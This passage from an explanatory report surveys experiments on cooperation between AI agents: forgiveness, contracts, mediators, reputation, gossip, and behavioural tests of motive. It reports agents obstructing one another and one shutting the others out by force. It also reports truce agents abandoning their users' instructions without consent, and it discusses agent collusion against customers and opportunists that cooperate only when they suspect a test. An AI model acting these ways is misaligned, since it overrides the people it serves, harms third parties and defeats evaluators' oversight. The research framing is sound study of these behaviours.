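Forgiveness helps because agents sometimes defect by accident, for example by misreading a price or sending an order late. Suppose the two operators from the theory section, with T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, both play tit-for-tat, and one defects by mistake. In the next round, its partner copies the defection, while the first operator copies the partner's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, and each earns an average of 4 a round instead of 6, until another accident breaks the cycle. Under grim trigger, both earn 2 a round for the rest of the game.

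Generous tit-for-tat overlooks some defections at random. One of Affonso's scripted partners overlooks 10 percent of them. If both players overlook a share *g* of defections, one mistake leads to an average of (1 − *g*) / *g* retaliations in a long game. That is nine retaliations when *g* is 10 percent and two when it is one third.

Too much forgiveness invites exploitation. In the theory section, a single defection against tit-for-tat gained 2 points and lost an expected 3.6 in the next round. If the partner retaliates only with probability 1 − *g*, defecting doesn't pay as long as

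3.6 × (1 − g) ≥ 2

which means that the partner can overlook up to 44 percent of defections. If T rises from 8 to 9, the gain becomes 3 and the limit drops to 17 percent. A moderate rise in temptation can thus leave a partnership standing while making it far less tolerant of accidents. A shorter future lowers the limit too, and the Gemini agent in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments did forgive less when matches were likely to end sooner.

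### Truces between agents with conflicting instructions

Agents that were never partners can also come into conflict because their users want incompatible things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on one piece of server software. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to obstruct them in return.

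Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. It counted an episode as a truce if all three agents agreed on a way to end the conflict. In other episodes, the conflict ended when one agent shut the others out by force or when all but one gave up, and in some it never ended.

Ninety-eight percent of episodes with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Anthropic attributes this to the older models' failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. But even in some episodes with the more capable Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and negotiated.

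Only one language could prevail, so at most one of the three users could get what they asked for. In many of the truces, the agents apologized in writing, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. That served the users reasonably well, because it let people make the choice.

Several truces between Mythos 5 agents were more questionable. The agents agreed to test which version of the software performed best and to keep the winner. In one case, the agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, proposed the contest because Rust would probably win, and reasoned that it should avoid being seen as "metric shopping", or choosing a measure because it favoured Rust. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The contest ended the conflict, and the losers kept to the result without anyone forcing them. But none of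 the users had agreed to this, and a user who needed a particular language for reasons other than performance would have lost out.

All three agents in each episode ran the same model. Agents from different companies might find it harder to recognize each other's motives or agree on a fair test.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

Outside arrangements can support cooperation when the agents' own responses are too weak to sustain it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested four kinds of arrangement, which they call mechanisms, on the same agents and games. The games include the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, both described earlier with their payoffs.

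The third game, the traveler's dilemma, resembles the vending machines' price-cutting. Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both would earn 5 by naming 5, but a seller who names 4 against a rival's 5 earns 6. Naming 3 against a rival's 4 earns 5 instead of 4, and the same reasoning leads both sellers down to 2.

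In the fourth, the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money, and at the same time a partner who quadruples it decides whether to share the proceeds. Each earns 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares, and 4 if neither does. The partner always earns more by keeping everything, so an investor who foresees this doesn't invest.

The six agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximize its own points. Together they made more than 50,000 decisions, but each match-up took place only three times.

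Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each agent met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. A fuller version of the record also showed what the partner's earlier opponents had done with others.

Mediation and contracts operated within a single round. A mediator plays for any agent that delegates its move, and chooses the move based on how many agents have delegated. A contract ties payments to actions and takes effect only if every agent signs. The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and the proposal that the most agents approved became available in the game.

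The table shows the agents' average payoff on a scale from 0, where every agent defects, to 100, where every agent cooperates. The figures for each game can be calculated from the published payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 89 | 36 | 33 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41 | 67 | 4 | 17 | 32 |
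| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 43 | 2 | 10 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 81 | 67 | 47 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 78 | 71 | 88 | 80 |

Without a mechanism to sustain cooperation, every agent except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Turning Gemini's reasoning on or off made no real difference. GPT-4o, the oldest model, still cooperated about half the time outside the public goods game and earned less than the others as a result.

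Contracts had the highest average, but most of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. The two did about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game. Contracts suit groups because, unlike retaliation, they can penalize a free-rider without hurting the partners that contributed. Mediation probably did worse in groups because a cautious mediator contributes only if all three agents delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen3 often did not.

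Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can sustain full cooperation between selfish players, and that repetition and the fuller form of reputation can too if the game is likely enough to continue. The simpler form of reputation can also do so with a short record, though in a weaker sense of equilibrium. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. Theory allows all of the mechanisms to succeed, so the large differences in the table reflect how well the agents used each one.

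Contracts sometimes divided the gains unevenly. Full cooperation in the public goods game gives each player 1.5, and universal defection gives each player 1. Under contracts, Qwen3 averaged 1.78 and Claude averaged 0.85, a gap caused by payments between the agents. These averages varied widely between repetitions, but they show that a contract can produce cooperation and still leave one partner worse off than with no partnership.

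### What happens when partners change or users switch models

Agents achieved 59 percent of the possible gain when they played repeatedly with the same partners, but only 32 or 23 percent when they met a new partner each round and had to rely on its record. These agents therefore handled a change of partner badly, which is one of the six incentive shifts described at the start.

The agents readily punished defection, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. But they hardly rewarded good behavior. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record at all, so an agent gains little by building a good reputation. Cooperation was lower with the fuller record, although that record should have helped because it shows whether a partner defected on an honest agent or on a known cheat. Reputation also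 worked slightly better when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what theory predicts. People may use reputation better than the models do, because a comparable human experiment found more giving when help came back through third parties than when it came back directly.

Tewolde and colleagues then estimated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned the most. They started with equal shares of the six agents and repeatedly increased the shares of those that scored above average. After 1,000 steps, payoffs had risen to 99 percent of the possible gain under repetition and to practically 100 percent under mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism, payoffs fell from 7 percent of the possible gain to 2 percent. Competition between models therefore supported cooperation when a mechanism made it profitable and reduced it otherwise. The researchers could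 not run this calculation for reputation.

The models did not learn during this process, which reused the payoffs from the original games. The same agents that cooperated under a contract defected without one, and they mostly justified their choices by their own payoff. There is little reason to expect them to keep cooperating if a contract lapses.

### Gossip among agents that never meet twice

Reputation can work much better than it did in *CoopEval*. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which a donor can give up an amount *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The two then swap roles and move on to new partners, and no pair meets again. A recipient can't repay or punish its donor, but it can post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

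If nobody hears about a refusal, refusing always pays. If everyone hears about it and gives nothing to known defectors, an agent that refuses saves *c* now but gets nothing in future. An agent that keeps giving alternately pays *c* and receives *b*. With a weight of γ on the next round, giving is worthwhile as long as γ*b* is at least *c*, or

γ ≥ c / b

The table shows how often agents gave in a version with no announced end, as a percentage.

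| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models. These followed the incentives closely, giving more as γ rose and mostly refusing to give when they knew which round would be last, even with gossip. Some of the other models kept giving when they knew the last round, where selfish players would not. The samples are small, with five runs per model and only four decisions per agent in each run. The results for Qwen3 and Gemini also varied widely between runs.

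Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of false gossip by adding two agents that never gave, praised each other and lied about everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars because they compared the messages with their own experience. A single agent that always refused to give and stayed silent also received less and less as word about it spread.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a rating of 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents were told which number was good. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. This may partly explain why reputation did so poorly in *CoopEval*, where agents saw a list of moves and payoffs without anyone's opinion of them. The *CoopEval* agents also faced a mixture of models, which may account for some of the difference.

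### A contract when the temptation grows

None of these experiments changed the payoffs after the agents had settled on a mediator or signed a contract. A calculation can show what to expect. Suppose two operators with T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0 meet for a single round and sign a contract under which a defector pays its partner a fine of 3. If both defect, the fines cancel out. An agent's payoffs are then:

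| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 3 |
| Defect, T = 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Defect, T = 11 | 8 | 2 |

At T = 8, the contract makes cooperating earn more whatever the partner does. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and even a selfish agent cooperates when there is only one round. At T = 11, defecting on a cooperative partner still earns 8 after the fine, so the contract no longer prevents it.

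If one operator defects and pays the fine, the other earns 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting too, so the result isn't mutual defection. One can end up with 8 and the other with 3. Together they earn 11, compared with 12 if both had cooperated, and the loss falls entirely on the one that cooperated.

A fine *F* deters an agent from defecting on a cooperative partner only if T − *F* is less than R, or

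F > T − R

The fine must therefore exceed 2 before the shift and 5 after it. Tewolde and colleagues use the same principle in their proof, setting the payment above anything a player could gain by deviating. But the players can calculate that payment only from the payoffs they know when they sign.

The operators could instead write a contract that ties the fine to the temptation payoff, setting it at T − R + 1. The fine would be 3 when T is 8 and 6 when T is 11, leaving a defector with 5 in both cases. They could also agree on a very large fixed fine, such as 20, which would deter defection until T reached 26. But a fine that large would ruin an operator that defected by accident, and a cautious agent might refuse to sign.

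A third possibility is to make the defector cover its partner's loss, R − S = 6. The partner then earns 6 whether or not it is betrayed, and the defector keeps T − 6, so the defector gains only if T is above 12. Above 12, defection also raises the total that the two earn together. With T at 13, the defector earns 7 and its partner 6, so neither is worse off than under mutual cooperation. Such a contract lets an operator serve the hotel that wants 500 bottles today, as long as it compensates its partner.

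The mechanisms are vulnerable to different payoff shifts. In the next table, retaliation means grim trigger with δ = 0.6, and the contract has the fixed fine of 3. The mediator cooperates for both operators if both delegate, and if only one delegates, it defects for that operator.

| Shift | Retaliation | Contract | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| T rises from 8 to 11 | Holds if the agents trust each other enough | Fails | Holds |
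| P rises from 2 to 5 | Breaks | Holds if each expects the other to cooperate | Holds |
| δ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | Breaks | Holds | Holds |

A contract does not depend on future rounds, so it works in the last round as well as in the first. The mediator does even better because it removes the temptation to defect. An operator that refuses to delegate faces a mediator that defects, so it can earn at most P and cannot earn T. This protection depends on the mediator defecting when only one agent delegates, because if it cooperated, that agent would be open to exploitation.

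An outside option worth more than R would defeat all three arrangements, unless the contract also charged a fee for leaving.

### Who has to observe and enforce

A contract needs someone who can verify each agent's action and penalize a defector, while retaliation needs only a partner that can see what happened. In *CoopEval*, the software that ran the game tracked every move and adjusted the points automatically, without error. Agents that trade with each other have no such enforcer by default, and neither the agents that traded votes for rewards nor the sellers in the Arena had one.

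If the enforcer catches only half of all defections, the fine must exceed 4 to deter defection at T = 8 and exceed 10 at T = 11. An agent that has already spent its money may be unable to pay a fine that large, so a neutral party could take a deposit from each partner before the round begins.

To tie a fine to the temptation payoff, T, the enforcer must know T as well as the agents' actions. This is easy when a public event, such as a surge in demand, raises T. It is much harder when the cause is a private offer, such as the supplier's secret rebate, which the operator has an incentive to hide. For private temptations, a fixed fine with a generous margin is more practical because the enforcer only needs to see whether the agent defected.

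An operator that receives a fine whenever its partner defects has a reason to make false accusations, so it shouldn't be the only witness. The enforcer could keep the fine instead, but then the betrayed partner would get no compensation.

A mediator can hold a partnership together without fines, but only if the agents let it make their decisions. They must trust it to play as announced, and it must have real control over their moves. If an operator delegates its pricing to the mediator and then offers customers a private discount, the mediator can't protect anyone from being undercut.

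All these arrangements would also help a cartel. In the three-seller example, a $40 deposit, forfeited by any seller that charged less than $2.15, would have cancelled the gain from undercutting for a day and kept the price high for customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion at others' expense. So whoever enforces contracts between agents also has to decide which ones to refuse.

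## Telling principled from opportunistic cooperation by behaviour

A well-designed contract makes cooperation the best choice for an agent that has signed it, whether or not the agent would otherwise keep its word. Cooperation is also the best choice in any partnership above its cooperation threshold, so principled, conditional and opportunistic cooperators all make the same moves there if their partner is loyal. To find out what an agent would do after an incentive shift, an experimenter has to create a situation in which the agent gains more by defecting.

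### How much one test can show

Suppose an operator thinks an agent is equally likely to be principled or opportunistic. A principled agent cooperates 98 percent of the time whatever the payoffs, allowing for occasional mistakes. An opportunist cooperates 98 percent of the time when cooperation benefits it and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the operator multiplies the odds that the agent is principled by the probability that a principled agent would behave as observed, divided by the probability that an opportunist would.

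| What the agent does | Probability if principled | Probability if opportunistic | Odds that it is principled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in 20 rounds where cooperation pays | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 to 1 |
| Cooperates once where defection pays | 0.98 | 0.10 | 9.8 to 1 |
| The same, but an opportunist would suspect a test | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Defects once where defection pays | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1 to 45 |
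| The same, but an opportunist would suspect a test | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 to 10 |

Cooperation when there is little temptation to defect does not help distinguish a principled agent from an opportunist, however many rounds it lasts. If the chance that an agent is principled starts at 50 percent, a single cooperative round under temptation raises it to 91 percent. But if an opportunist would suspect a test and cooperate 80 percent of the time to pass it, the same round raises the chance only to 55 percent.

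Even occasional suspicion makes a test weaker evidence. An opportunist that suspects a test one time in ten cooperates 17 percent of the time on average, which lowers the odds from 9.8 to 5.8. If opportunists always suspect a test, an agent has to pass it about twelve times to reassure the operator as much as one pass would if opportunists never suspected it. The twelve results would also have to be independent, which is doubtful if they all come from the same prompt.

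A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one only if principled agents rarely defect by mistake. If an awkward prompt leads them to defect 20 percent of the time, they defect as often as opportunists who suspect a test, so a defection doesn't help tell the two apart. An error rate of 20 percent is plausible, given how much prompt layout changed the behavior of GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

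The calculation also omits agents that never noticed the temptation, which would cooperate 98 percent of the time too. If the operator starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to be principled, opportunistic or inattentive, one cooperative round under temptation raises the chance that it is principled from 33 to 48 percent, and the chance that it is inattentive by the same amount. If the agent kept cooperating in repeated tests, the operator could almost rule out opportunism but still couldn't tell whether the agent was principled or inattentive.

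### Tests that remove one selfish reason at a time

An experimenter can narrow down why an agent cooperates by removing the selfish reasons one by one. The examples below use the earlier payoffs of T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, with a 0.6 chance of another round.

| Test | Example | What continued cooperation rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-game payoff shift | T rises to 20 after ten cooperative rounds | The agent stayed only because the payoffs favored it | It missed the change |
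| Known last round | The prompt states that round 10 is the last | It feared punishment later in the game | It never worked out that nothing follows |
| Unobserved move | Deliveries sometimes fail by chance, and the partner can't tell a failure from a defection | It feared the partner's reaction | It suspects that somebody is watching |
| Partner who cannot retaliate | The prompt states that the partner cooperates in every round | It expected retaliation | It doesn't believe the prompt |
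| Side offer | A third party pays 10 for one defection | Nobody had offered it enough to leave | It suspects a trap |
| Reworded game | The same payoffs appear as a delivery contract, with a different layout | One phrase or layout produced the cooperation | It recognizes the game anyway |

Behaviour can separate the two motives only if the temptation to defect (T) is large. At T = 11, a self-interested agent that trusts its partner still does better by staying, so its cooperation doesn't reveal its motive. At T = 20, defecting is worth 23 and cooperating 15, so there is little doubt that an opportunist should defect.

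The unobserved move is the hardest test to make convincing. *Why humans might help strangers* describes a similar problem in human evolution. People can never be certain that nobody sees them, so natural selection may have favored usually behaving as though somebody does. An opportunist in the running example gains 2 by defecting and loses an expected 6 if its partner finds out, so it should cooperate if it thinks the chance of discovery is above one third. Raising T to 11 increases the gain to 5, and the agent should then cooperate only if it thinks that chance is above about 83 percent. A stronger temptation makes the test less sensitive to the agent's suspicion that its partner will find out. It may not help if the agent suspects its operator is watching, because the operator could replace it, and that loss isn't in the payoff table.

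Side offers can also reveal an agent's limits. In the running example, an opportunist should accept any payment above 4 for a single defection. If the chance of another round rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the partnership is worth more to it, and the payment has to exceed 14. A principled agent may also defect for a large enough payment, but it should be able to state that limit before the game, and the limit shouldn't depend on how long the game is likely to last. An experimenter could ask for the limit first, then make offers above and below it in both a short game and a long one.

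Detecting inattention requires a separate control. Suppose R drops from 6 to 1, below the 2 that each agent gets from mutual defection. Cooperation no longer benefits either partner, so even a principled agent has no obvious reason to continue, and one that still cooperates probably isn't reading the payoffs. Most of the models that paid into a "climate account" when there was no risk to insure against would have failed this control.

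Some benchmarks deliberately leave out the rounds that would best distinguish principled from opportunistic cooperation. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) includes a prisoner's dilemma that ends at random to reduce last-round effects, and its main score is a model's average payoff per round. Its payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, which put the cooperation threshold at a one-third chance of another round. Above that threshold, a principled agent and an opportunist can both cooperate throughout and earn the same score. The design is sensible for measuring strategic skill, which is the benchmark's purpose.

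### What 25 models did in the last round

Affonso's comparison of 25 models does include a known last round. Its main finding is that cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The models differed much less at coordination, where both players gain by making compatible choices. All 25 succeeded between 62 and 85 percent of the time.

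The 48-fold gap is approximate. The rates pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the El Farol game, and the models at the two extremes faced different partners. GPT-5 Nano and fifteen other models, mostly small ones, played each other, themselves and scripted strategies. Opus 4.6 and eight other frontier models played only the scripted strategies, once per pairing. Counting only rounds in which the partner had just cooperated reduces the effect of this difference in partners, and the gap is still 44-fold.

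The next table gives cooperation rates in percent. The first two columns show how often a model cooperated after its partner cooperated or defected, and the last two show how often it cooperated in the final rounds.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
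| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at almost the same rate in round 9, so their rates in that round could not have predicted the gap between them in round 10. How models treated their partners earlier in the game didn't predict their last round well either. Affonso classes Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 as "strict reciprocators", which usually return cooperation and seldom overlook a defection. Yet in the last round Sonnet 4.5 cut its cooperation almost in half, and GPT-4.1 almost stopped cooperating.

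The figures also make retaliation the more likely explanation for Opus 4.6's decline in cooperation over the ten rounds, since its cooperation rate didn't drop between rounds 9 and 10 and it rarely cooperated after a defection. Affonso reports that in the standard prisoner's dilemma, the frontier Claude models cooperated 100 percent of the time with a script that always cooperates, which must include the last round.

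A selfish agent that understood the game would have defected in the last round, because its partner could no longer retaliate. This is some of the best published behavioral evidence for principled cooperation, but it comes from a single game per model. Affonso planned versions with different cover stories, goals and personalities but did not run them at scale, so nobody knows whether the result would hold if the game were reworded. The models may also not have worked out that their partners couldn't retaliate after the last round.

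The behaviour of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B doesn't fit any of the motives considered here. It cooperated 14 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 22 percent of the time after its partner defected. *The Memory Curse* attributes to the same model a wish to repair trust, which could explain the 22 percent but not the 14 percent.

### Inferring a strategy from an agent's moves

Software can search a record of play for the rule behind the moves as well as the cooperation rate. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on artificial games between players that followed one of four known strategies, sometimes with 5 percent of their moves changed at random. A neural network designed for sequences coped best with the random moves, and named the right strategy about 94 percent of the time. The researchers then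 applied it to ten-round games between language models, taken from FAIRGAME, a software framework for such experiments, and kept only the classifications made with more than 90 percent confidence.

By this method, Llama 3.1 405B most often played win-stay, lose-shift (46.5 percent), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often cooperated unconditionally (31.7 percent). However, some of the paper's findings are inconsistent. Its conclusion describes the same Llama model as frequently defecting in every round. The main text describes play in Vietnamese as leaning towards defection, but the appendix reports more unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese than in any other language.

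A cooperative game rarely contains the moves that would distinguish the strategies. The table shows what three of the four strategies do after each possible round; the fourth always defects.

| Last round | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only the partner defected | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Only the agent defected | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
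| Both defected | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit all three strategies equally well. Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift differ only after the agent itself has defected, so an agent that never defects could be following either. Huynh and colleagues therefore counted an ambiguous game towards every strategy that fitted it, which means the percentages they report depend partly on how many games were ambiguous.

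The classifier also has no category for opportunists and uses only the agents' moves, not the size of the payoffs. At fixed payoffs, it can label an opportunist as a tit-for-tat player. An experimenter could still use the method by classifying the same agent before and after a payoff shift. A principled agent should keep its strategy, while an opportunist should switch to constant defection once that yields a higher payoff. This would need far more than ten rounds, and Huynh and colleagues plan games of over a hundred rounds.

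### Groups that match while individuals differ

Averages over many agents hide motives, as averages over many rounds do. Suppose a group cooperates 54 percent of the time under temptation. With the probabilities used at the start of this section, an equal mixture of principled agents and opportunists would produce that rate, but so would a hundred identical agents that each cooperate 54 percent of the time. An operator could keep the principled agents in the mixed group and replace the rest, but selecting among the identical agents would make no difference.

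Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch of this kind in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. In an earlier experiment, people had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors in two large networks. One was a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbors each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbors each. The researchers replaced each player with a language model and called the two moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognize the game. They compared nine models on the grid and continued with a version of Meta's Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to the human figure.

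| | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: average cooperation | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Grid: standard deviation between individuals | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Uneven network: average cooperation | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Uneven network: standard deviation between individuals | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |

Cooperation among the Llama agents fell early and then leveled off, as it had among people. On the grid, the agents were much more alike than people are. In the uneven network, their individual cooperation rates seemed to vary about as much as people's, but the full distribution of those rates was further from the human one than that of simulated players who all cooperated at random at the human average rate.

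The agents' decision rules also differed from those of humans. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how an agent's next move depended on how many of its neighbors had just cooperated. Among grid agents that had cooperated in the previous round, the chance of cooperating again differed from the human figure by an average of 39 percentage points. Among those that had defected, the neighbors' cooperation had the opposite relationship to the next move from the one seen in humans. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought the group closer to the human data in some respects but didn't correct the decision rules.

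The researchers selected the model for its average, so the similarity in averages is weak evidence. The differences in rules matter more if the payoffs change, because each agent would respond by its own rule, and two groups with the same average could then behave quite differently.

### Cooperating without looking at the temptation

So far, the experimenter has presented an agent with a temptation and watched what it did. A partner may also learn from whether the agent checks how large the temptation is. People tend to trust a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) built a game around this observation in *Cooperate without looking*.

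In the envelope game, player 1 receives a sealed envelope in each round. It contains the temptation to defect, which is low with probability *p* and high otherwise. Player 1 decides whether to open the envelope and then cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees both choices and either ends the relationship or continues it, in which case another round follows with probability *w*. If player 1 cooperates, it earns *a* and player 2 earns *b*. If player 1 defects, player 2 suffers a loss and player 1 earns *c*ₗ when the temptation is low or *c*ₕ when it is high, both of which are more than *a*.

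Suppose one vending-machine operator, the storekeeper, stores another's stock, and each round a trader sends the storekeeper a sealed offer for it. Keeping the stock safe earns each operator 6 per round. With a 0.6 chance of another round, a lasting partnership is worth 6 / 0.4 = 15 to the storekeeper. If the storekeeper sells the stock, it earns 8 in four rounds out of five and 30 in the other, and the partner loses 30.

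A storekeeper that opens every envelope will sell when it finds an offer of 30. On average, its partner then gets 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 30 = −1.2 a round and would do better without it. In general, an agent that looks can be relied on only if the partnership is worth at least as much as the largest temptation:

a / (1 − w) ≥ cₕ

Now suppose the partner ends the relationship as soon as the storekeeper opens an envelope. Looking then makes this the last round, so the storekeeper might as well sell whatever the offer, for an average of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 30 = 12.4. That is less than 15, so it does better by leaving the envelopes closed and keeping the stock safe. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when the partnership is worth at least as much as the average temptation:

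a / (1 − w) ≥ p·cₗ + (1 − p)·cₕ

The partner has to leave if the storekeeper opens an envelope, even if no sale follows. If it left only after a sale, the storekeeper could open every envelope, sell only at 30 and earn an expected 20.8. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, there is also an equilibrium without any cooperation, in which player 1 always defects and player 2 always leaves.

Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from thousands of random mixtures. Cooperation without looking emerged, but it lasted only if enough partners ended relationships with those who looked. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, argued that people cooperate without calculating in order to show that others can trust them.

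In the envelope game, a storekeeper that leaves its envelopes closed is a principled cooperator by the definition used here, because it cooperates even in a round when selling would earn it 30. This habit also serves its long-run self-interest, but only while the average temptation stays low. In the example, the habit stops being worthwhile if the rare offer rises above 43, or if offers of 30 arrive in about a third of all rounds. A single large temptation would therefore distinguish this agent from an ordinary opportunist, while a permanent shift in the offers might lead both to defect.

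The idea does not transfer directly to language-model agents. Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can look while appearing not to, which is plausible for people, who hesitate or ask questions. In most of the experiments described so far, the agent's prompt listed every payoff, so the agent had in effect looked at them before making any choice. It could leave the numbers out of its written reasoning, but that would be easy to do and would not prove that it had ignored them.

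An operator could recreate the envelope in software by keeping the temptation out of the prompt until the agent requests it, and by showing the partner a log of the requests. The partner would have to trust the log, and the operator would have to close other channels through which the trader's offer might arrive, such as an inbox. An agent that never sees its payoffs also can't tell when it should leave a partnership. A filter could address this by passing on only warnings that both sides had agreed to in advance, such as a warning that mutual cooperation now earns less than mutual defection.

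The same software would allow another test of motive. An experimenter could tell the agent that its partner won't learn about some of its requests to open an envelope. An agent might open those envelopes out of curiosity and still cooperate. But if it opened them and defected whenever the offer was large, while leaving envelopes closed when its partner would find out, its cooperation without looking would be only for show.

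## Telling principled from opportunistic cooperation by reasons, training and internal evidence

Experimenters can't fully tell from an agent's moves alone why it cooperates when tempted to defect. They can also read the reasons it writes down, train a model towards a known motive and see how it plays new games, or measure what happens inside the model as it chooses.

### The reasons agents give

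In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pot, which grew by 60 percent before the members shared it equally. Members of one group could then spend tokens on rewards, which gave the recipient one token for each token spent, and on punishments, which took away three. The prompt did not give the agents a goal.

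If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes, so it earns more by free-riding unless sanctions change that. The table shows the average contribution and how often agents gave 5 tokens or fewer, which the researchers counted as free-riding.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
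| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The last five rows show OpenAI's reasoning models of the time. They contributed less than the other models, but o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode, so reasoning didn't always lead to free-riding.

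The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the agents' written reasons into categories. Agents whose groups became more cooperative used cooperative arguments 63.4 percentage points more often than agents whose groups collapsed into defection. The defecting agents cited the Nash equilibrium 32.3 points more often and the benefits of free-riding 28.2 points more often.

These gaps show that models' reasons and moves are correlated, but they would be correlated even if the reasons had no influence on the moves. The paper also names only one model, o1-mini, as collapsing, so the 63.4-point gap may mostly reflect how that model writes.

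An agent can also give selfish reasons for cooperating. In an example from the paper, Llama 3.3 contributed all 20 tokens to maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", and because other agents might reward it. The first reason is mistaken, because the agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each one it gave. It may have been an opportunist that miscalculated, in which case correcting the error could end its cooperation. The agents in *CoopEval* also justified most of their choices, including many cooperative ones, by their own payoff.

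### Whether a stated reason caused the move

A model can settle on a move and then produce a reason that fits it, even if it writes the reason before the move. The private plans in *When Agents Lie* have the same problem.

Whether a model writes anything before choosing can certainly matter. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of four older open models play fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. When the prompt asked only for a move, the three larger models cooperated in every round. When it asked them to reason step by step first, Llama 3 70B almost always defected, and the two Qwen 2.5 models cooperated in roughly 15 and 22 percent of rounds. (These percentages are estimates from the published distances to mutual defection.)

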